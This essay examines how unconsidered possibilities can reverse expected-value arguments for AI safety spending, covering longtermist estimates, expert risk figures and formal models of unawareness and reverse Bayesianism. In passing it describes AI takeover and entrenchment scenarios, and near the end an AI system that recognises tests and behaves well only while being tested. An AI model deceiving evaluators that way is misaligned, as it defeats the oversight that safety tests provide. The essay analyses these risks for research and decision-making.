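# Unconsidered possibilities in expected-value arguments about AI risk

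## The expected-value case for reducing AI risk and its list of possibilities

In an expected-value argument, a person lists the possible outcomes, assigns each a probability and a value, and recommends the action with the highest sum of probability times value. Many of the best-known arguments for spending money on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have this form. Proponents reason that advanced AI might kill humanity or permanently take away its control over its future, and that this loss would be so enormous that even slightly reducing its probability is worth a great deal.

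An expected-value calculation covers only the futures on its list. A person cannot take a possibility into account if she has not thought of it, or has thought of it only in very coarse terms. Philosophers and economists call this condition unawareness. The omission is sometimes harmless, but adding the missing possibility can also turn the better option into the worse one, which is called a sign flip.

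### Options, outcomes and credences

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), introduce the framework with an episode from Australian pest control. A conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, can release a moth that may eat it or keep digging the plants out by hand. The outcome depends on her choice and on whether the moth will eat the cactus, which she does not know. The cactus may disappear, it may thrive, or it may thrive and she will have wasted money on moths.

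To choose, she needs numbers, and the ones here are invented. Some are credences, meaning her degrees of belief in propositions, expressed as probabilities. Say her credence that the moth will eat the cactus is 0.6. The rest are values: 1 for a vanished cactus, 0 for a thriving one, and −0.1 for a thriving one plus the wasted money. The expected value of an option is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's value times its probability given the option chosen:

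EV(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × V(outcome)

Releasing the moth has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0.56, and digging has an expected value of 0, so she should release the moth. Expected value measures how good a choice is given the information the chooser had beforehand (*ex ante*). The real moth did wipe out the cactus in the 1920s, but if it had failed, that alone would not have shown that releasing it was a bad choice.

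### The argument from the long-run future

The AI argument has two versions, which differ in whose lives they count. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) develops the long-run version in detail. It claims that the most important thing about present actions is their effect on the far future. It tests this claim with a demanding comparison, asking whether $100 does more good when spent on changing the far future or on insecticide-treated bednets. Bednets save a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average.

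That depends on how many lives are still to come. If civilisation stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, the figure is 10^14 (a hundred trillion). If it fills the Milky Way with digital minds, the figure is 10^45. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate of the expected number, but also repeat the argument with 10^18 and 10^14 for readers who distrust the more speculative scenarios.

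AI matters to this argument because it could put the world into a state that lasts as long as civilisation does. The argument includes two ways this could happen. In a takeover, an artificial superintelligence (a system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain) gathers resources to pursue its own aims and eliminates or suppresses people. In an entrenchment, an authoritarian state gets superintelligence first and uses it to make its rule permanent.

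They estimate at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse over the coming century, and they assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert at least 1% of the cases. So $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and a $100 donation, a ten-millionth of that sum, lowers it by one in a trillion. If the future holds 10^24 lives, the donation saves a trillion lives in expectation. On the two smaller estimates of the future, it saves a million or 100.

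Even 100 lives is 4,000 times what bednets achieve. Asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness save more lives than bednets on the two larger estimates of the future but fewer on the smallest, where a further $100 saves 0.00003 and 0.02 lives respectively. AI safety is the only one of the three causes that beats bednets on every estimate, but its inputs are also the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence guides cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety work. They show that their case would fail if there were 10^14 future lives, the chance of catastrophe were 0.001%, and a billion dollars averted only 0.001% of that risk, because $100 would then save 0.001 lives, fewer than bednets would. They regard that combination as unreasonable.

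The scenarios in the long-run sum differ in size by so many powers of ten that the largest one with any credence tends to dominate the rest. A credence of 0.01% that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10^32 to the expected number of lives, whatever else one believes. The authors note that their scenarios do not exhaust the possibilities. For their purposes, an omitted scenario with a bigger future only strengthens the case, as long as it favours the same option. An unconsidered vast future in which AI safety spending did harm would dominate the sum just as easily in the other direction.

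### The argument from people now alive

The near-term version of the argument is that if there is a substantial chance that AI will kill or subjugate people within a few years, ordinary concern for those people is reason enough to act, even without considering distant descendants. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length from a lecture that Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control Earth, and that a person would have about as much hope of stopping them as of stopping the US military alone. He thought it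 reasonably likely that many people would die.

Christiano gave different estimates of the risk for different courses of action. He called takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible, but he hoped for better odds because he hoped governments would slow it down. A week later, he told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk for the coming year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year on the current trajectory. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. The formula calls for credences like these, which are tied to things people might do.

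The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* gives a threshold for the near-term version of the argument. Anyone who can cut existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion saves lives more cheaply than the charities GiveWell ranks highest, whatever weight future generations get. One percent of roughly eight billion people is 80 million, so the threshold is a little under $3,000 a life.

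The near-term version of the argument needs a higher probability of catastrophe than the long-run version, because its stakes are smaller. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious inputs, the risk is 0.1% and $1 billion averts a hundredth of it. If we count only the eight billion people alive, $100 then saves 0.008 lives, about a third of what it would save if spent on bednets. The near-term version overtakes bednets once the risk of everyone dying passes about 0.3%, if $1 billion still averts a hundredth of that risk.

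Most current estimates are well above that threshold, though they cover different outcomes. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates of 10–20% from the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers the outcome a lot less likely than nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two higher figures for extinction. Geoffrey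 Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

Large surveys give lower typical answers but show no more agreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, whose estimates of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered around a median of 10%, and he warns that they are probably repeating what humans have written. Hinton calls any such number a wild guess. The guesses are still evidence of what well-placed people believe, and it would be odd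 to plan as if the true figure were known to be negligible. But none of them measures how much a given safety programme would lower the risk, which the expected-value argument also needs.

### Three ways a comparison can be incomplete

The simplest gap is a missing outcome. The conservationist in Steele and Stefánsson's example never considered that the moth might become a pest itself and eat native plants. Her table omits that result, so it gets no probability and no value. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, a person can be unaware of a possibility because she has forgotten it or because no one alive has thought of it yet.

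Adding an overlooked outcome to the list does not always change which choice is best. The people who decided to build Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904 did not consider the climate, because almost nobody then knew that burning coal could change it. If they had known, they would have had one more reason to build the plant.

An outcome on the list can also be too broad to value. "No AI takeover" includes both futures in which people flourish and the permanent dictatorship in Greaves and MacAskill's entrenchment scenario. Someone who assigns it one high value has averaged over these futures without distinguishing them. If a safety programme changes their relative likelihood, for example by determining which country reaches superintelligence first, her calculation will omit that effect.

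Greaves and MacAskill reply that coarse descriptions are like any other shortage of information. A more detailed description might change the expected values, but so might learning more facts, and a rational person acts on the information she has. The analogy is good when she can sensibly estimate the average value of a coarse outcome, but weaker when she has no idea what that outcome includes, because she then has nothing to average.

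Options can be missing too. The conservationist might have used a targeted chemical if she had thought of one. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a donor in the Middle Ages who wants to help the far future. The donor would not have considered the value of science, and so would not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution. They might have paid to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. Missing options weaken the AI argument less than the other gaps do, because an unlisted option doesn't change the comparison between AI safety work and bednets. Greaves and MacAskill need only a lower bound on how much good money can do for the far future, and finding a better option would raise that bound. It would, however, refute the bolder claim that AI safety is the best use of money.

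Leaving a possibility off the list differs from ordinary uncertainty, which is not knowing which listed possibility will come true. The expected-value formula was designed for ordinary uncertainty. When Yampolskiy says 99.99% and LeCun says very unlikely, they disagree about the probability of an outcome they have both considered. Even if they agreed on the probability, they could still have left something off the list. For the same reason, the tight clustering of estimates from Kauk's language models around 10% is no evidence that extinction and survival, as those models describe them, cover everything that matters.

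The problem of unconsidered possibilities also differs from the problem of tiny probabilities. Many people distrust any argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else, as the chance of heaven does in Pascal's wager. The long-run version is open to this objection, since a $100 gift has a one-in-a-trillion chance of changing the outcome. Christiano's 10% is too high for the objection to apply, at least to the danger itself. Yet his list may be as incomplete as anyone's, and what people have failed to foresee might be quite probable.

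### A made-up example

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect of an incomplete list. Someone must decide whether to fund an AI safety programme. She lists two possibilities, a good future worth 1 and an AI takeover worth 0. If her list is complete, the chance of takeover is 10% without the programme and 9.9% with it. Greaves and MacAskill assume that a billion dollars would cut the risk by this proportion, one hundredth, and 10% is the size of risk that Christiano and others state.

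She also admits that her list may be incomplete. The catch-all hypothesis, C, is that none of the listed possibilities is true. She gives C a probability of 0.2 whichever option she takes, which leaves 0.8 to divide between the good future and the takeover.

| Outcome | Value | Probability without the programme | Probability with the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 1 | 0.72 | 0.7208 |
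| AI takeover | 0 | 0.08 | 0.0792 |
| Catch-all (C) | unknown | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Over the listed possibilities the programme gains 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008. What it gains or loses if C is true depends on the unlisted difference, written d, which is how much better or worse the programme is than doing nothing in that case. The whole comparison is then:

total difference = 0.0008 + 0.2d

The programme's expected value is higher by 0.0008 if d is zero, and by more if d is positive. The ranking reverses if d is below −0.004, because 0.2 × (−0.004) = −0.0008, which cancels the gain.

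A d of −0.004 is small. It would arise if, in the situations she has not thought of, the programme made something as good as her good future 0.4 percentage points less likely and something as bad as a takeover 0.4 percentage points more likely. To cancel the benefit she can see, the unlisted harm has to be four times as large (0.004 against 0.001), because C is only a quarter as probable as the rest of her list. If c is the probability of C and g is the gain if the list is complete, the expected gain becomes negative when d falls below −g(1 − c)/c. With g at 0.001, that threshold is −0.019 when c is 0.05 and −0.001 when c is 0.5.

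A greater danger from AI widens the margin only to the extent that the programme reduces the risk by more. If the chance of takeover is 50% and the programme still removes a hundredth of it, g is 0.005 and the threshold moves to −0.02. A programme that cut a 10% risk to 9% would have a wider margin, with a threshold of −0.04. Astronomical stakes do not change the sign of the total if the unlisted consequences also play out over the whole future, because multiplying every value in the table by 10^24 then multiplies both the listed gain and d by that factor.

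The example doesn't determine whether d is positive or negative, let alone whether it is below −0.004. Much of the dispute about unawareness is over what a reasonable person may assume about d. Someone who thinks her evidence doesn't determine a single figure might use a set of probability functions, called a representor.

Coarse descriptions of the possibilities can undermine the argument even without the catch-all. Suppose the list is complete, but "good future" covers many different futures, and the programme slightly worsens the mix, lowering their average value from 1 to 0.998. The expected value with the programme is then 0.901 × 0.998, or about 0.8992, compared with 0.9 without it. The 0.2% fall in the average value of the good futures outweighs the 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of the bad one.

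So far C has had the same probability under both options, which is a simplification. A safety programme might change which AI systems companies build, or who controls them, and so make it more or less likely that the world ends up somewhere nobody foresaw. For an option A, let c_A be the probability of C given that option, L_A the expected value if the list is complete, and U_A the expected value if C is true. Then:

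EV(A) = (1 − c_A) × L_A + c_A × U_A

Comparing A, the programme, with B, doing nothing, and writing d for U_A − U_B, the difference splits into three terms:

EV(A) − EV(B) = (1 − c_A)(L_A − L_B) + c_A × d + (c_A − c_B)(U_B − L_B)

If the programme leaves the probability of C unchanged, the last term is zero and the formula reduces to the simple one. Otherwise the last term measures the effect of making the unlisted futures more or less likely, and it can be decisive even when d is zero. Suppose that without the programme the unlisted futures are worth 0.5 on average, against 0.9 for the listed ones. If the programme raises the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.202, the last term is 0.002 × (−0.4) = −0.0008, which cancels the gain. If it lowers the probability to 0.198, the gain doubles.

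## Formal models of possibilities a person has not thought of

The funder in the made-up example gave a probability of 0.2 to a row of her table that she could not describe. The model of knowledge that economists and logicians usually use cannot represent such a row, because it assumes that a person is already aware of every possibility. Researchers have tried to relax that assumption since the 1980s, but it is difficult to do so without making the person either aware of everything or ignorant of everything.

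### A person who knows all the states

The standard model starts from a set of states, Ω. Each state is a complete description of one way things might be, and exactly one of them is true. An event is a set of states, so "an AI takeover happens" is the set of states in which one does. In each state, the person considers some states possible, and she knows an event if it happens in all of those. It follows that she always knows Ω, because every state she considers possible belongs to Ω. The model therefore cannot represent her as ignorant of which states there are, even if she has no idea which one is true.

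The usual model of knowledge assumes that anyone who does not know something knows that she does not know it. This assumption fails for someone who is having a house built and has never imagined that city regulations might forbid the driveway she wants. She does not know about the rule or realize that she does not know about it. At first, dropping the assumption seemed enough to model unawareness. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, test a model without it on a joke about Sherlock Holmes. A dog would have barked at a human intruder, and a cat would have howled at a canine one. Neither made a sound, so Holmes concludes that nobody came in, while Watson draws no conclusion.

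The model has three states: a human intruder (a), a dog intruder (b) and no intruder (c). In a and b, Watson hears an animal and knows what happened. In c, he still considers all three states possible, so he does not know that there was a human intruder. He also does not know that he lacks this knowledge, because to know that he would have to rule out a, the only state in which he has it. He therefore looks unaware of the human intruder.

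But Watson is unaware of the human intruder only in state c, so the event "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" is {c}. In every state he knows that he does not know {c}, which makes him aware of {c}, and so he would be aware of exactly which thing he was unaware of.

### The impossibility result

Dekel and colleagues set three conditions that rule out such cases. Write U(E) for the event that the person is unaware of E.

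- Plausibility: if she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it.
- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of a particular event E.
- AU introspection: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of U(E), her own unawareness of it.

These look modest, but together they are fatal to the standard model. The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose that she is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is unaware of U(E).
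2. By plausibility, applied to U(E), she does not know that she does not know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, there is no state in which she knows U(E). "She does not know U(E)" is therefore true in every state, which makes it the event Ω.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, she does not know Ω.

In symbols, with ¬ for "not" and K for "she knows":

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω)

In the standard model, a person always knows Ω, the set of all possible states. This property is called necessitation, and it means she can never be unaware of anything. Suppose we drop necessitation but keep monotonicity, the rule that anyone who knows an event also knows whatever it implies. Then a person who does not know Ω knows nothing, because every event implies Ω.

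Dropping both rules does not help either. Dekel and colleagues add a condition that is hard to reject, which is that someone who is aware of a possibility knows trivial truths about it, such as "if there is a takeover, there is a takeover". In the standard model, every trivial truth is the same event, Ω, so a person who does not know Ω is aware of nothing. If the funder has never thought of a permanent dictatorship, she cannot know that an AI takeover will either happen or not.

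Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, replies that a person who is unaware of something violates necessitation, so nobody can use necessitation to refute the model. He proposes a revised rule that allows for unawareness. But giving up necessitation is not enough to save the model, because the argument from trivial truths does not rely on it.

Dekel and colleagues blame the combination of two assumptions. The first is that the same states serve as both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the person's own, although the person's descriptions should be less complete if she has missed something. The second is that whether she knows a statement is true, or is aware of it at all, depends only on the set of states in which it is true.

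### Adding sentences or adding spaces

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's awareness operator, which dates from the 1980s, avoids the second assumption. In their model, a person implicitly believes every sentence that is true in all the states she considers possible. The model also lists the sentences she is aware of, and she explicitly believes a sentence if she implicitly believes it and it is on the list (de Jager 2009, *Now that you mention it, I wonder*). The funder can then explicitly believe "there will be a takeover or there won't" without explicitly believing "there will be a dictatorship or there won't", although both are true in every state.

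The list can contain any sentences, so the operator can represent many kinds of limitation, including a failure to work out consequences. It is less good at representing why a possibility is missing. De Jager gives the example of a viewer of the BBC's 1957 April Fools' Day broadcast about a bumper spaghetti harvest in Switzerland. She considered the possibility that spaghetti does not grow there and rejected it on the evidence of the programme, but she never imagined that the BBC might be joking. The model excludes both possibilities from her beliefs in the same way, although only the second should occur to her when someone mentions the date.

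Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replace the single set of states with several sets, ordered by how much detail their states can express. A simple set might contain two states, a good future and a takeover. A more detailed set might also specify whether a democracy or an autocracy gets superintelligence first, which makes four states. Each detailed state corresponds to exactly one simple state, found by deleting the extra detail. The true state can be in the detailed set while all the states that a funder considers possible are in the simple one. In those states, "a democracy gets superintelligence first" is neither true nor false, so she is unaware of it.

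This blocks the proof at its third step. The negation of a statement now covers only the states in which the statement can be expressed, so "she does not know U(E)" is no longer true in every state of every space. She can fail to know it and still know every trivial truth in her own vocabulary. Heifetz and colleagues show that their structure meets the conditions proposed in earlier work. The structure can also represent one person's beliefs about what another has thought of, which is useful for studying negotiations and games.

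The structure suits new distinctions better than new outcomes. For example, a permanent human dictatorship is neither a good future nor an AI takeover. If the richer space includes it, it must correspond to a state in the poorer space, so the funder's own space would need a state for "neither". But none of her states represents outcomes she lacks the words to describe.

### Believing that something is missing

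None of the three conditions forbids a person to think that she has overlooked something. KU introspection only forbids her to know which thing it is. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, points out that the general belief is consistent with the conditions, but that it takes a richer language to state it, one with the phrase "there is". The order of the words is then crucial:

K(there is a p such that U(p)): she knows that there is something she is unaware of.

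There is a p such that K(U(p)): there is something that she knows she is unaware of.

A satisfactory model should allow the first without the second, but in some earlier awareness logics the first could never be true. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, build such a model with a single set of states by denying that the conditions of Dekel and colleagues must hold in all of them. Some states are in a model only to represent what a person is unsure about, and the analyst need not think that they describe a real situation. The conditions themselves require such states. By the first two steps of the proof, an unaware person does not know that she does not know of her unawareness. To represent that, the model needs a state that she considers possible and in which she does know of her unawareness, so KU introspection fails in that state.

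Their example has four states, numbered 1 to 4, and only state 1 needs to satisfy the conditions. In state 1 she considers all four possible. In each of the others she would know which state was true. What she can conceive of also varies:

| If the true state is | She cannot distinguish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 and 4 from one another |
| 2 | 3 from 4 |
| 3 | 2 from 4 |
| 4 | 2 from 3 |

She is unaware of any event that includes one of the states she cannot distinguish and leaves out another. Every row of the table has such an event, so in state 1 she knows that she is unaware of something. To know that she is unaware of a particular event, she would have to be unaware of it in every row. The event would then have to separate state 3 from 4, 2 from 4, and 2 from 3. This is impossible, because each state is either in the event or outside it, so at least two of the three must be both in the event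 or both outside it. There is therefore no particular event that she knows she is unaware of.

In a model where events are sets of states, "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" is the same event as "there is a black hole and there is no black hole", because neither is true in any state. Anyone who can think about sheep can think about this event, so if awareness of "A and B" always brought awareness of A, they could also think about black holes. Fritz and Lederman therefore give up that principle, both for what people attend to and for what they have the concepts to conceive of. Someone who finds this too odd to accept can go back to lists of sentences, where the two contradictions are different items.

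People can also refer to an idea they don't understand. In one of Elliott's cases, an alien says in its own language that a man is unaware of the proposition that skirnobs, a fruit from its planet, are poisonous. The man doesn't understand the remark, but he can still think that whatever the alien just said is true. Similarly, a funder could believe that a certain expert has spotted a danger that she has not. Elliott warns that the alien case is a less secure counterexample to AU introspection than it seems. If the man has ordinary concepts, he could also think "the fruit it just mentioned is poisonous", so he would not be wholly unaware of the proposition.

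### Awareness contexts, expansion and refinement

The models so far deal with knowledge and belief. To calculate an expected value, the funder also needs probabilities, and Steele and Stefánsson build a model for that purpose. They start with the basic propositions that a person is aware of, which they call her awareness context. Every combination of true and false for these propositions is a candidate possibility. She discards the combinations that she regards as inconsistent, such as renting and buying the same flat at once. The rest are her possibilities, and she assigns probabilities to them and to whatever she can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". (Mathematicians call such a collection an algebra.)

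In their example, a tenant is deciding whether to buy a flat or go on renting, and wants to be sure she can cover her expenses. At first she considers only whether her rent will go up, which gives two possibilities for each option and four in total. Then she realises that her landlord might sell the flat she rents, which adds one possibility for each option and makes six. Then she hears that the central bank may raise interest rates. That would matter only if she bought, so each of the three buying possibilities splits in two, making nine in total.

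The landlord's sale is an expansion, a new possibility inconsistent with all the old ones, whereas the interest rate is a refinement, a new distinction within possibilities the tenant already had. To define the difference formally, Steele and Stefánsson describe each possibility by listing the basic propositions that are true in it. A pure expansion adds new lists and leaves the old ones unchanged, while a pure refinement replaces every old list with longer ones. By this definition, the lists for the tenant's renting possibilities should also have become longer, but Steele and Stefánsson leave them unchanged to keep the table simple.

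If the AI safety funder leaves out the catch-all, she also starts with four possibilities, since she can fund the programme or not and the future can be good or end in a takeover. Suppose she realises that people might use AI to set up a permanent dictatorship, which she counts as neither a good future nor a takeover. Adding this third outcome is an expansion and gives her six possibilities. If she instead asks for the first time whether a democracy or an autocracy will get superintelligence first, she makes a refinement, which splits each of the original four possibilities in two.

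A refinement can reverse her ranking without adding any new outcome. In the earlier example, lowering the average value of a good future from 1 to 0.998 was enough to do this. The programme could have that effect if a good future is worth 1.1 when a democracy gets there first and 0.9 when an autocracy does. If the two are equally likely without the programme, and the programme shifts their probabilities to 49% and 51%, the average falls to 0.998. After a refinement, she has to divide the probability of each old possibility among its parts, whereas after an expansion she has to assign some probability to an outcome that had none. Under reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule for doing this, she keeps the old probabilities in the same proportions.

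Steele and Stefánsson let a person's awareness context include a proposition for possibilities that she suspects she has left out, and they use it to model people who plan for later discoveries. They do not include this proposition in everyone's awareness context, partly because many people do not suspect that anything is missing.

### De Canson's objection

The probabilities in an awareness context must add up to 1, so a person without such a placeholder is certain that one of her listed possibilities is true. De Canson objects in *On Algebra Relativisation* that this person should then be willing to bet her life on it. The example is a filmgoer who can think of only two genres, comedies and thrillers. If those are her only possibilities, she must be certain that tonight's film is one or the other. But being unable to name a third genre does not make her think that there is none. The funder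 would likewise have to be willing to bet everything on the future being either good or an AI takeover.

De Canson wants the model to cover everything that a person takes to be possible, including what she cannot describe. A catch-all holds whatever her describable possibilities leave out, whether or not she has it in mind. Awareness growth is then never an expansion. When the funder thinks of the dictatorship, she divides the catch-all, C, into the dictatorship and a smaller remainder. A person lacks a catch-all only if she actively believes that nothing else could be true, and in that case taking the bet would be rational from her own point of view.

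Steele and Stefánsson had answered an earlier version of this view in their book. A full catch-all would cover every other way the world might be, and they doubt that anyone can grasp such a totality without being able to specify its parts. They also want a model that fits people who never wonder whether their list is complete. De Canson finds nothing mysterious about believing in something unspecified, since many scientists think nobody has yet proposed the correct theory of what they study.

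Both accounts include a row for unlisted possibilities if the funder admits that her list may be incomplete. They disagree only about a funder who has not considered whether it is complete. Steele and Stefánsson's model describes the calculation she is doing, while de Canson's describes what she would be committed to if she considered the question. De Canson's is better for judging an argument about AI risk, because forgetting to mention other futures is no reason to think them impossible.

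If the funder uses a catch-all, she can take the dictatorship's probability from the 0.2 she set aside, leaving the good future at 0.72 and the takeover at 0.08. Without one, she has to take it from the 0.9 and 0.1 she has already given to those two outcomes.

### Reasoning as if the missing possibility were false

Franke and de Jager (2008), in *Now that you mention it*, interpret an unaware person's certainty as an assumption she does not know she is making. They imagine a woman who has lost her keys. If she had thought of every possibility, she would assign a probability of 0.24 each to the nail behind the door, the telephone, her pocket and the car, and 0.04 to the sugar jar. But she has not thought of the car or the sugar jar, so she behaves as if the keys could not be in either and assigns a third to each of the other three places. Then a friend asks whether she left them in the car.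 The question gives her no information about where the keys are, but she now assigns a quarter to each of the four places.

The general rule is to start with the probabilities the person would have if she were fully aware and condition them on the missing possibilities being false. In the AI example, the table with the catch-all can serve as the fuller view. Ruling out C means dividing the other probabilities by 0.8, which restores the funder's original figures for a complete list. If the funder has never thought about what might be missing, she calculates a gain of 0.001 instead of 0.0008 + 0.2d, and no value of d, however bad, can change her decision.

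On this view, her certainty is much weaker than an ordinary conviction. De Jager notes that giving up a belief based on evidence requires reexamining that evidence, whereas an assumption of this kind often disappears as soon as someone mentions the alternative. This somewhat weakens de Canson's objection, because offering the filmgoer a bet on her life that the film is a comedy or a thriller would probably make her wonder about other genres. But it does not justify a calculation that nobody has questioned, because the person still acts on the assumption until someone questions it.

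The rule does not fit every kind of unawareness. Franke and de Jager also describe a farmer with no eggs who has never thought of baking shortbread. He has never considered whether shortbread needs eggs, so he assumes neither that it does nor that it doesn't. Similarly, a funder who has not asked which country will get superintelligence first has not assumed that it will be a democracy. Her single value for a good future applies whether or not it is one.

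A person can sometimes work out that she has missed a possibility without being told. If the woman checks the nail, the telephone and her pocket and finds nothing, she has ruled out every place on her list, so she can infer that there is another, though not where it is. The funder can't find out this way until after she has made her decision, because she can rule out everything on her list only once the future has turned out to be neither good nor a takeover.

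## Changing probabilities when a new possibility comes to light

Suppose the funder has no catch-all and, before she decides, a colleague mentions the possibility of a permanent dictatorship. She had given the good future a probability of 0.9 and the AI takeover 0.1. If she gives the dictatorship 0.2, she must lower the other two by a total of 0.2, and she needs some way to divide that reduction between them.

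### Why ordinary updating does not help

The standard Bayesian rule for learning is conditionalisation. When a person learns that A is true, her new credence in any proposition B becomes her old credence in B given A:

new P(B) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Conditionalisation always removes possibilities and shares out their probability among those that remain. Ruling out the catch-all, for example, turned the funder's 0.72 and 0.08 back into 0.9 and 0.1.

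The funder, by contrast, cannot apply the formula, because her old credences include no probability for a dictatorship, alone or in combination with anything else. She has started to take the possibility into account, but she has not learned that a dictatorship will occur.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that she run conditionalisation backwards. Write P for her credences before the discovery and P⁺ for her credences after it. For any two old possibilities A and B that exclude each other and had some probability:

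P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose someone gives a good future probability 0.9 and a takeover 0.1, then realises that a dictatorship is also possible. If she gives the dictatorship probability n, she multiplies each old probability by 1 − n. With n = 0.2, the good future falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the takeover to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the good future is still nine times as likely as the takeover. If she later rules out a dictatorship, conditionalisation restores the original probabilities. If she discovers a new distinction but no new outcome, she splits each old possibility's probability among its parts, keeping each total the same.

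Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. They assume that a person's choices fit expected-value reasoning both before and after the discovery, and they add two assumptions to link the two periods:

- Invariant risk preferences: the discovery does not change how she ranks gambles with known odds over the old outcomes.
- Awareness consistency: if two actions have the same result in every newly discovered state, she ranks them as she did before, by their results in the old states.

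When two actions have the same results in the new states, those states cancel out of the comparison, so her choice depends only on the new probabilities of the old states. Before the discovery, it depended on their old probabilities. She must choose the same way before and after the discovery for every such pair of actions, and her values have not changed, so the new probabilities of the old states must be proportional to the old ones, which keeps their ratios the same. *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), by the same economists, derives this result from axioms weaker than those of expected utility. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities.

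The argument depends mostly on awareness consistency, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Someone who ranks actions by the old states exactly as before has already decided that she learned nothing from the discovery about the relative likelihood of those states.

The rule also protects the funder's ranking less than it seems to. In Karni and Vierø's theory, a state specifies what each available action would lead to. Two actions and two outcomes give four states, three of which are enough to reproduce the funder's original figures. She assigns a probability of 0.9 to a good future whatever she does, 0.099 to a takeover whatever she does, and 0.001 to a good future only if she funds the programme. A third outcome raises the number of states to nine. The rule reduces her three old figures to 0.72, 0.0792 and 0.0008, but it does not determine how she should spread the remaining 0.2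 over the five new states.

If she puts all of it on a dictatorship that happens whatever she does, the programme is still better by 0.0008. If she instead puts 0.002 of it on the state in which the programme leads to a dictatorship and doing nothing leads to a good future, the probability of a good future is 0.722 without the programme and 0.7208 with it. If a dictatorship is worth 0, like a takeover, the programme is now worse by 0.0012, so her ranking has reversed even though she kept the ratios between her old probabilities.

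### When the discovery is evidence about the old possibilities

Steele and Stefánsson argue that it can be reasonable to change the ratios between the probabilities of possibilities already considered. In one of their examples, a woman sees her partner enter her best friend's house on an evening when he said he would be working late. She concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for her birthday, a possibility she had not considered. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, because she has a new explanation for what she saw. Similarly, when Einstein proposed special relativity, physicists changed their views on a question they had already considered, whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed.

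A new distinction can have the same effect. Someone is wondering whether the foreign film at her local cinema will be a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to her that the difficulty of the language matters too. She knows that the owner is simple-minded and probably chose a film with simple language, and she associates simple language with thrillers. She therefore becomes more confident that the film is a thriller, although her list of genres has not changed.

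An AI case of this form might start from safety tests. Suppose that the funder once thought it equally likely that the AI systems companies were building were safe, which would lead to a good future, or unsafe, which would lead to a takeover. She expected a safe system to pass its tests for certain and an unsafe one to pass with a probability of one in nine. The systems passed, which is how she arrived at 0.9 and 0.1. Then she reads that an AI system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, an idea that is new to her. If she thinks that a quarter of unsafe systems would do this, the chance that an unsafe system passes becomes:

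1/4 + (3/4 × 1/9) = 1/3

Her odds on a good future fall from nine to one to three to one, so her probability of a good future is now 0.75 and her probability of a takeover is 0.25. Under Reverse Bayesianism, she would have to keep the odds at nine to one and trust the tests as much as before. In this case, the discovery strengthens the argument for the programme. If the programme still removes a hundredth of the takeover risk, its gain rises from 0.001 to 0.0025.

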